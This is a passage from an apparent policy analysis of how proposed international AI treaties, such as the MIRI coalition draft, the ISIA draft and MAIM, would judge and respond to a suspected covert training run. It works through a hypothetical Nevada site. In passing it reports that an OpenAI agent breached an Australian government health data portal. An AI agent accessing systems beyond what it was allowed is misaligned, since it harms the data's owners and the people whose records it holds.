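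China cancelled the maritime talks in 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and did not resume them until 2024. Either country could boycott an AI commission in the same way. The AI dialogue may be especially vulnerable because it began within trade negotiations, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

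### What other countries lose

Russia's 9M729 missile threatened Europe far more than it threatened the United States. But apart from a few former Soviet republics, European states had no seat on the commission that discussed it. In December 2018, NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the American finding that Russia had violated the treaty. The Netherlands said it had confirmed the violation with its own intelligence, while governments without that capacity had to rely on their allies' intelligence. None of these governments could stop the United States or Russia from ending the treaty.

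AI incidents can affect other countries too. According to VOA, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not entitle Australia to a warning about such an incident.

Private settlement also has a disadvantage for other countries. The United States could drop a complaint about a Chinese training run in return for lower tariffs, and other governments might never learn of the complaint. The two powers could also forgive each other's breaches while holding everyone else strictly to the rules.

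A supporter of the two-power model could answer that a working limit on the two leaders would keep other countries safer than a fair agency that neither leader would join. Scher and colleagues expect most other states to follow the two powers for the sake of security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and they see sanctions as a possible way to persuade the rest.

Given the politics of 2026, a treaty between the United States and China might be easier to agree than a global one, but it might still be unachievable. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, VOA reports, but he may not want a bilateral cap either. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed (Khaleej Times). Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National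 Security Council, thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA.

If Washington and Beijing did negotiate one, they could publish the date of each complaint, the clause involved and whether they had resolved it. This would let other countries, such as Japan and Brazil, know that there was a dispute to ask about, without revealing where a data centre was or how anyone had found it.

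## Who may act on a breach, and can they act before it is found?

When two governments judge each other's compliance, each also decides alone how to respond. Under a treaty with an agency, the agency's council usually makes a finding, members take their own measures, and the most serious cases go to the UN Security Council, which can order every country to join in. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can block such an order. The coalition draft keeps these steps, but its Article XII also lets a single state act before anyone has made a finding, with military force as a last resort.

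### Where the usual chain breaks

If a state ignored a finding against it, the coalition's council could call for sanctions, but each government would decide whether to impose them. The UN Security Council can make sanctions compulsory for all UN members, including states that never joined the AI treaty. That takes nine of its fifteen votes, with no permanent member voting against.

Scher and colleagues suggest that their council could take its recommendations to the Security Council, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. This would add three vetoes to the two already in the coalition draft. If the United States and China agreed that Arland had trained a prohibited model, Russia could still veto compulsory sanctions. The two powers could stop selling chips to Arland anyway, which might hurt it more than a UN resolution. A case against the United States or China would probably never reach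 the Security Council, since either could veto the finding.

### Sanctions that return unless the Council votes otherwise

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a way around the veto. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the Security Council lifted the sanctions it had imposed between 2006 and 2010. The other governments in the deal were worried about what would happen if Iran later cheated, so they included a way to restore the sanctions that nobody could block, as Just Security explains. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) sets out the steps of this "snapback":

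1. A participant that believes another is in "significant non-performance" can complain to the deal's Joint Commission. The commission has up to 35 days to resolve the matter, and can involve foreign ministers and an advisory board.
2. If that fails, the participant notifies the Security Council, which starts a 30-day clock.
3. If no member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must propose one and put it to a vote.
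4. If the Council has not adopted such a resolution by the end of the 30 days, the old sanctions return automatically.

A permanent member can bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a reverse veto.

Under the Iran nuclear deal, sanctions can return without a finding that Iran broke it. The advisory board's opinion is not binding, and a state that believes Iran is in breach can start the countdown to renewed sanctions by complaining. This gives the accuser a lot of power, but the negotiators had fixed the penalty in advance, and the UN Security Council had already approved the same sanctions once.

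Britain, France and Germany sent their notification on 28 August 2025, two months after the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance. They cited a stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the deal's limit. They had offered to delay if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They could not wait much longer, because the mechanism was due to expire on 18 October and Russia would take over the Council's presidency that month.

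On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members supported it and nine opposed it, so it failed without a veto (United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal's term by six months failed by the same margin (United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). Axios' *UN Security Council moves to impose "snapback" sanctions on Iran* (2025) reported that the sanctions were to return at 8 p.m. on 27 September, when it was already 28 September in Europe.

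### Did the sanctions really return?

Russia, China and Iran say that they did not. In their view the European notification was void, so the sanctions ended for good when the Council's resolution on the deal expired on 18 October. Sedehi sets out their arguments:

- The Europeans skipped the first step. They had opened the dispute process in 2020, but the Joint Commission never met on the complaint.
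- They had broken their own promises. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran received few of the economic benefits it had expected, and the Europeans kept or imposed sanctions of their own.
- They acted in bad faith, because Iran had signed a new agreement with the IAEA on 9 September and they went ahead anyway.

The objection about the skipped step is the hardest of these to dismiss. The deal is an annex to the resolution, so the two can arguably be read together, and the Europeans had once criticised Iran for not exhausting the same process. Britain answered that the resolution requires only that a participant give notice. RUSI's *Snapback* agrees that the Europeans were fully within their rights. The argument about broken promises is legally weaker, because the International Court of Justice has been cautious about letting a state's own misconduct defeat its claim.

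In August 2020 the United States had tried to trigger the same mechanism, but most of the Council ignored the attempt on the grounds that the United States had left the deal. Even an automatic penalty therefore depends on other governments accepting that whoever triggered it had the right to do so.

The sanctions on Iran also depend on people to enforce them. A committee of all the Security Council's members oversees them and decides by consensus, so Russia or China can stop it from adding a company to the sanctions list, investigating a violation or even adopting an agenda. The panel of experts that gathered evidence for the committee has lapsed, and Russia and China can block a new one. Governments that accept the sanctions can still apply them, but the committee is unlikely to act against those that don't.

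The return of UN sanctions also set back the inspectors. Iran responded by moving to suspend its new agreement with the IAEA, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

An AI treaty has no old sanctions to bring back, but its drafters could list penalties in advance. For example, members could agree to stop chip exports to an accused state a set number of days after a complaint, unless the council voted to let the exports continue. Each exporter's customs service would enforce the ban, so there would be no sanctions committee for a member to block. However, on a council of two, either power could cut off the other's chip imports by refusing to vote for continued exports, even without good evidence.

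The Iran deal's timetable would also be much too slow. In 30 days, Arland's 4,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform about $4.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations, four times the coalition draft's cap. In the full 65 days, they could perform almost nine times the cap. The treaty would need deadlines measured in days. It should also specify whether a complaint is valid if the accuser skips a step.

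### What Article XII allows

Article XII of the coalition draft lets any party take protective action without a vote if it has "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is pursuing superintelligence in violation of the main limits, or is about to. Examples include cyberattacks to sabotage AI development, seizure of chip clusters, and military strikes on hardware. The target can be a party or a country outside the agreement.

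The draft requires the action to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in urgent cases, the state must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical", and may not use the action as a pretext to change a government or take territory. It must also publish a statement of what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop.

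The acting state judges for itself whether most of these conditions are met, including whether its evidence is credible, whether the case is urgent and whether milder measures have failed. The action must end if the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped. But if the United States were bombing a data centre, it could veto the certificate that would oblige it to stop.

Afterwards, the council reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If it finds that the action failed any of these tests, it can impose the same penalties as for any other violation. Under the ISIA draft, a majority of fifteen members could condemn a great power's attack, and the council would also report to the conference of all parties. The coalition draft would let either power veto such a ruling.

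Suppose China wrecks Arland's chips with a cyberattack. Arland says the chips were running a weather model, the United States believes Arland, and the council makes no finding. Article XII forbids parties to retaliate against an action that meets the article's conditions, but China and Arland disagree about whether the cyberattack met them. Arland does not know whether it may retaliate, and its allies do not know whether they may impose sanctions on China.

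The drafters could settle this by treating an attack as unjustified unless the council approves it within, say, 30 days. The drawback is that China's rival could then withhold approval even from a justified attack. But if an attack were presumed lawful when the council deadlocked, either power could use force and then vote to protect itself.

### Would a worried government wait?

Scher and colleagues hope that short deadlines, such as the five days an accused state has to answer a complaint, will persuade states to wait for a ruling before they act. The smallest cluster of H100s that could complete a run at the cap in five days, at 40% of peak speed, is

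$$N = \frac{10^{24}}{3.4 \times 10^{19} \times 5} \approx 5{,}900$$

A larger data centre could finish a training run above the cap before its government had to answer. However, finishing such a run would not normally be a catastrophe. The drafters deliberately set the cap low because nobody knows where the danger begins, and dozens of existing models had already passed the cap. A government that caught a run just above it could usually wait a week without much risk. It would have less time if the run were much larger, or if better algorithms had made the same amount of computing more dangerous.

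Secrecy is a bigger problem than speed, because the procedure begins with a notice to the accused state, which could then copy its model to another country or move its chips. A government that thinks it may have to attack therefore has a reason not to complain first. Article XII doesn't require it to complain, either. The article's list of measures to try before force includes neither a complaint nor a request for an inspection, although the list is only illustrative.

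States are most likely to wait for a ruling when the suspect is a country like Arland. If the United States and China both supported an inspection, Arland would have to admit inspectors within a day, and a refusal would be useful evidence. Neither power would have much reason to strike before then. But if China suspected an American laboratory, the United States could block the ruling, so China would have less reason to wait for it. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it considers necessary for its own security.

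A treaty could still make waiting more attractive by requiring a state to request an inspection before it uses force, unless it could show that even a day's delay would be too dangerous. The state could withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors arrived, as it can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The accused state would have to have no veto over the inspection, since otherwise a guilty great power could use the rule to delay everyone else.

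### Is it self-defence?

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Article XII relies on the self-defence exception, on the grounds that the scale and speed of the threat may require states to act pre-emptively.

Lawyers disagree about how early a state may act. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (2015) distinguishes anticipatory self-defence, in which a state is virtually certain who will attack, when and where, from preventive self-defence, in which it lacks that certainty. Many governments and scholars accept anticipatory self-defence. Some think a state may act even earlier, while others think it must wait until the attack happens.

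A training run is hard to treat as grounds for self-defence, even under the more permissive views of when a state may strike first. The developer may not intend to harm anyone, and the treaty drafters worry about superintelligence being made by accident. Nobody could say when the harm would occur, or be sure that it would. A strike on the data centre would therefore usually be preventive, and preventive strikes have less legal support than strikes against an imminent attack.

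Defenders of Article XII can reply that the usual test makes no sense for this kind of threat. If a superintelligence would kill everyone, the last chance to stop it comes before it exists, when there is no attack to cite. This is a serious argument for changing the law, but it depends on a prediction about AI that many governments do not accept. A rule that allowed force whenever a state sincerely feared a rival's technology would also allow attacks on many laboratories.

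Scher and colleagues cite several precedents, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. These show that states use force against weapons programmes, but not that doing so is lawful. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor. Reactions to the 2025 strikes were more divided. Many Western governments pointed to Iran's violations, while many developing countries called the strikes illegal. A finding of non-compliance can make an attack easier to defend politically, but it gives no state the right to attack.

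Corrupting a training run over a network, without physical damage, might not count as a use of force, although it could still violate the other state's sovereignty. Article 51 of the UN Charter requires a state that claims self-defence to report its actions to the Security Council immediately. Article XII of the AI treaty lets a state delay its public statement until "security permits", so a state that followed only the treaty could break the Charter.

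### Can a state agree in advance to be attacked?

Each party would promise not to treat a justified protective action as aggression, which comes close to consenting to force against itself. A government can make an intervention lawful by inviting foreign troops onto its territory, but it is much less clear that it can consent years ahead to an attack that it opposes when the time comes. The UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it, and international lawyers widely regard the ban on aggression as a rule that states cannot set aside by agreement.

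Cyprus is a discouraging precedent. Under the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved the right to take action alone to restore the island's constitutional arrangements if they could not act together. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974. Lawyers still dispute whether "action" included force, and Turkish troops remain on the island.

The African Union's founding treaty is a better model. It lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, but only after a decision by its assembly of leaders. An AI treaty that required a similar collective decision would give the accused state more protection than Article XII does and would be harder for one government to abuse.

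Parties to a treaty cannot use consent to justify attacking a country that never joined, because a treaty creates no duties for outsiders without their agreement. The coalition draft would still deny outsiders AI chips and commit its parties not to impede reasonable measures to stop outsiders from building superintelligence. Parties could lawfully refuse to sell to an outsider, but they would need a valid claim of self-defence or the Security Council's permission to bomb it.

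The Security Council could also turn the AI treaty's main limits into obligations for every UN member. It did something similar in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. The United States and China could propose such a resolution for AI, but Britain, France and Russia could each veto it. The resolution would also have to authorise force explicitly. Otherwise, it would give states outside the treaty new duties without giving anyone the right to attack them.

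### Sabotage without a treaty

Some strategists think states will threaten each other's AI projects whether or not a treaty exists. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described this system of threats and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the core argument that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance, so each would threaten to sabotage any project that endangered its survival.

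The sabotage could begin with covert interference in a training run and escalate to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres. There would be no treaty to break, so nobody would have to find a breach. Each government would watch its rival and decide when a project had gone too far.

| Route | What starts a response | Who can stop it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council referral | Nine votes in the Council | Any permanent member |
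| Iran deal | One participant's complaint | The Council, by adopting a resolution that no permanent member vetoes |
| Coalition draft, complaint procedure | A finding by the council | The United States or China |
| Coalition draft, Article XII | One party's view of the evidence | No one |
| MAIM | One state's view of the threat | No one |

MAIM's main attraction is that it needs no agreement between governments that distrust each other. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says such a system may be the default. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM would slow both sides down rather than speed them up as a race does.

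Mutual sabotage works only if each side can see what the other is doing and reliably disrupt it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a government could miss a real advance, or mistake ordinary work for a threat and sabotage it. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because AI has no clear red lines and it is hard to tell who carried out an attack. If Arland's chips failed, Arland might blame China for an American operation or a faulty update.

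Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, object that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". An article in AI Frontiers replies that seeking total dominance is the coercive act, and that threatening to stop it is self-defence. It concedes that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. Until more governments do, a state that carried out its threat would have trouble persuading others that it had acted in self-defence.

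MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also criticises the proposal for red lines that are unclear and impossible to monitor, and doubts whether the threats would be credible. The coalition draft tries to fix part of this. It treats the threat of protective action as core to making the agreement work, and states it explicitly to avoid doubt. It also adds a numerical line and shared evidence about who has crossed it, both of which MAIM lacks. A government that can check its rival's declared data centres is less likely to attack one by mistake.

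The same measures would make an attack easier. Parties would have to move their large chip clusters into declared facilities, so each great power would have an up-to-date list of the other's facilities to target. That would strengthen deterrence, but a government that expected a war might refuse to declare its facilities, or bury its data centres and disconnect them from outside networks. *Against racing to AGI* says that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which would risk nuclear escalation.

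## How would one suspected training run be handled under each design?

Suppose Chinese intelligence intercepts messages suggesting that the US government is training a model with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP at an unregistered site in Nevada. Satellite pictures show a new building with enough power for about 10,000 H100s. The US government says the building is a records archive. This case is hypothetical and would proceed the same way if the two countries were swapped.

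A site that size could finish the run in about three days. Of the main designs, only the ISIA draft offers much chance of a binding finding in that time, and only if the United States cooperates or openly refuses to.

### How much time is there?

The time to reach the cap depends on the number of chips, $N$, and the share of their peak speed that the run achieves, $u$:

$$t = \frac{10^{24}}{N \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times u} \text{ seconds}$$

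The costs below scale up the figure that Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s in 2025, about $500,000.

| H100s at the site | Approximate cost | Time at full speed | Time at 40% | Could intelligence services find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 3 hours | 7 hours | Yes, easily |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 28 hours | 3 days | Probably |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 12 days | 29 days | Unclear |
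| 16 (allowed outside monitoring) | $500,000 | 2 years | 5 years | Very difficult |

A council would therefore have the least time to act on the sites that are easiest to find. It would have most of a month for a site with 1,000 chips, but it might never hear about the site.

There may be even less time than this. These estimates assume 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 works about twice as fast at 8 bits, so the run in Nevada might take only a day and a half. Both MIRI drafts also set a lower cap of $10^{23}$ FLOP on further training of models that existed before the treaty. Ten thousand chips at 40% of peak speed would exceed that cap in seven hours. The United States has many such models, so further training may be the more likely way for it to cheat. The run may also have started days before anyone in Beijing read the messages.

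China does not have to prove how much training took place. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, notes that a treaty can set its threshold as a total amount of computing or as a processing speed. The MIRI drafts do both. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips breaks the 16-chip limit as soon as it exists, whatever it is computing. If inspectors got inside, they could establish that breach by counting the chips.

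### The case under each design

| Design | Who opens the case | Who judges | Who can block it | Earliest finding | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA-style agency | The director-general, using Chinese intelligence | The board, by majority | No single member | Probably weeks | Referral to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto |
| ISIA draft | China or the agency's staff | The council, by majority | No single member | About 2 days | Loss of chips, calls for sanctions, or force by any party |
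| Coalition draft | China or the technical body | The United States and China together | The United States | None without American consent | China refuses to approve American runs, or uses force |
| Facilitative committee, on Montreal's timetable | China, the secretariat or the United States itself | All parties, on the committee's advice | The United States can refuse a visit | About 3 months | Advice, a caution or loss of privileges |
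| Certification | The agency, through an audit | The agency | Depends on voting rules nobody has written | None if the site is military, otherwise the next audit | Trade restrictions |
| Enforcing hardware | No one | No one, once the rules are set | Anyone who can supply chips without the device | No finding | Chips with the device stop at the cap |
| Joint-project monopoly (MAGIC) | Any member | No one | No one, as there is no vote | None | Export controls |
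| Bilateral commission | China | Each government for itself | The United States | None that binds both | Retaliation or withdrawal |

The estimate for an IAEA-style agency is based on the North Korean case, the closest precedent for one that begins with intelligence about hidden sites. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected sites, and its Board found North Korea in non-compliance about seven weeks later, which was quick for the Board. In that time, the Nevada site could complete about 17 training runs at the cap.

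Under the ISIA draft, China could skip the complaint procedure and ask for an inspection. If the council approved it that day, the United States would have to open the site within 24 hours, and the council could vote on a breach the day after. If the council first waited for an American reply to a complaint, the finding would take at least five days. The draft is unclear on whether the council must wait.

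The United States would probably not open the site. But refusing would also be a violation, and the council could establish that on the second day without knowing anything about the chips. If the authorities arrested an American engineer for leaking the messages, the arrest would also violate the treaty, according to the If Anyone Builds It text. Parties would have to offer her asylum, and any non-disclosure agreement she had signed would not count against her.

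The coalition draft has the same short deadlines, but the United States could veto the inspection on the first day. China could respond by refusing to approve new American training runs. If it thought that was not enough, the only stronger measures it could take on its own would be trade sanctions and protective action. The draft would therefore bring China close to using unilateral force within a day or two, even though the draft is meant to make such force unnecessary.

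Certification was not designed to deal with a suspected training run, but if the site belonged to an American company, other countries could act without proving that the United States had broken a rule. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose that India, Japan, Brazil, EU members and others require pre-release testing and independent audits for access to their combined markets. This would put pressure on a company that wanted to sell its model abroad, but would not affect a model that a government kept for itself.

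Signed reports from devices like those in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* could help the United States show that its declared data centres followed the rules. But China suspects the United States, which is also home to the leading chip designer, of hiding undeclared chips in the building in Nevada. Reports from the declared chips can't show that this building is empty.

A bilateral commission would give China little more than a place to raise the matter privately. The incident channel that the US and China agreed on in September 2026 would offer even less. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* compares it with the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. The US and China have no shared definition of an AI incident.

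### If the suspect is a small state

If the building were in Arland instead, the coalition draft would be one of the fastest designs rather than one of the slowest. If the United States and China agreed, they could order an inspection within hours and make a finding the day after inspectors entered. Arland has no vote, and it buys its chips abroad, so losing access to them would hurt it.

Most of the other designs also work better against Arland. Trade restrictions would hurt a small economy more, and if every major supplier fitted enforcement devices to its chips, Arland would find it hard to obtain 10,000 without them. A bilateral commission has no formal role because Arland is not a member, but the two powers could use it to agree on action against Arland.

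The governments judging the case could be wrong. If the building really is an archive, Arland can make its case to fifteen governments under the ISIA draft, including some with no stake in the outcome. Under the coalition draft it has to persuade at least one of two, and those two may already have settled the matter between themselves as part of a trade deal. The coalition draft lacks procedural protections, which matters less to the United States because it has a veto than to Arland, which doesn't.

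### If the suspect never joined

A state that has not signed a treaty cannot break it, so under most of the designs there would be no violation to rule on. Both MIRI drafts limit the complaint procedure to disputes between parties. The council could ask a non-party for information or propose an inspection, but the non-party would not have to cooperate. The drafts "encourage" parties to help detect dangerous work in non-party states but do not require it.

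Against a state outside the treaty, the remaining measures are refusing to sell it chips and protective action. That state could therefore be attacked without any procedure for answering the accusation, while a member would have five days to reply to a complaint. The drafters may see this as a reason for states to join, but a mistaken attack is also more likely to start a war if the target never promised to tolerate such attacks.

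Certification works best for countries that don't join, because it treats them like countries that fail certification. MAGIC's export controls and enforcement devices would also affect any non-member that relied on imported chips.

A member could try to become an outsider by withdrawing. Both MIRI drafts require 12 months' notice, and during that year the state must send its large chip clusters abroad or permanently disable them. Arland might comply if the alternative was an attack, but the United States probably would not. A government that wanted to train a prohibited model quickly would have no reason to give notice.

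### If a company acted alone

Suppose instead that an American company built the site and hid it from Washington. Telling the US government, which in the original case would warn the party breaking the rules, might now be the fastest way to stop the run, since American police could reach the building well before foreign inspectors.

Whether the United States has broken the treaty depends on which duty the council applies. Under the MIRI drafts, a state must not "permit" training above the cap, and a government can argue that it did not permit what it did not know about. But the state must also "ensure" that every large cluster is in a declared facility, and that duty has no exception for stolen chips or for a company that deceives the government.

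The IAEA's Board made no finding against South Korea, whose government said it had not known that its scientists were enriching uranium. An AI council might reasonably be as lenient towards a government that raided the site and handed over the evidence, but it should be less lenient if the government had ignored a large new power connection in the desert.

A facilitative committee suits this case much better than the original one, because the government has a reason to report the breach and might want help tracing other hidden chips. Certification also fits well, because the agency would ask why the regulator missed 10,000 chips, and the answer might justify suspending the certificate.

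Article XII of both MIRI drafts handles this case badly, because China could sabotage the company's chips on American soil while the US government was still working out who owned them. If force is a last resort, China would normally have to ask the US government to shut the site down first, but it could claim there was no time.

### Gaps that keep coming back

Several of the same gaps appear whoever the suspect is, perhaps partly because much of the research concerns a different part of the problem. *How to Catch a GPU* divides an AI agreement into rules, technical mechanisms, and an institution that enforces the rules and settles disputes. It examines only the technical mechanisms, which is a sensible limit for one paper but leaves the institution still to be designed.

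**Appeals.** Neither MIRI draft lets a state appeal against a finding. The ISIA draft does let parties, such as a developer waiting for a permit, appeal when the agency takes too long to approve a declared run. An IAEA-style agency offers arbitration, but not for "not able to verify" findings. The joint-project plans with a tribunal or adjudication body come closest to providing an appeal, but they do not specify who could challenge that body's rulings.

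*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes dispute and arbitration procedures open to companies, researchers and the public as well as governments. That would help the owner of a data centre that inspectors had shut down by mistake. Its main model is the WTO, which shows how such a system can fail. The WTO's appeals body lost the ability to hear new cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members.

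A Montreal-style committee bars the accused state from helping to write its recommendations. An IAEA-style board lets an accused member vote, but one vote in 35 rarely changes the result. In the Nevada case, the lack of a recusal rule would decide the outcome only under the coalition draft.

**Standard of proof.** No design specifies how sure the judge must be that a prohibited run took place. Under certification, a country must show that its regulator works, which partly avoids the problem. Hardware that enforces the rules replaces the judgment with a measurement. Neither approach would help a council decide whether intercepted messages and a power line were enough proof.

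**Withdrawing a finding.** Suppose the council condemns Arland and later learns that the building was an archive. Neither MIRI draft has a procedure for correcting the record or returning the chips. Under the ISIA draft, a majority could presumably reverse the decision. Under the coalition draft, reversal would apparently need consensus, so either power could keep an innocent state condemned by withholding its consent.

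Certification bodies do lift penalties after a country fixes a problem, as FATF did for Senegal and Kyoto's enforcement branch did when it reinstated Greece. But a falsely accused state would want a finding that the original judgment was wrong, and neither body made one in these cases.

**Deadlock.** The coalition draft does not specify whether a deadlocked council has cleared the accused or left the case open, so China could bring the same complaint about Nevada repeatedly and the United States could block it each time. A tied vote under the ISIA draft raises the same question, though ties should be rare. An IAEA-style board is less likely to deadlock because it decides by majority. *Advancing a Global Framework* proposes arbitration partly to resolve deadlocks, but this could help only if the accused power had agreed in advance to accept the arbitrators' decision.

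**The finished model.** At the speeds in this case, a finding will often come after training has ended. The penalties listed in the MIRI drafts don't expressly cover the model, but the list is open-ended, so the council could still order the United States to hand over or delete it. Without such an order, removing all 10,000 chips from Nevada would still leave the United States with the model trained on them.
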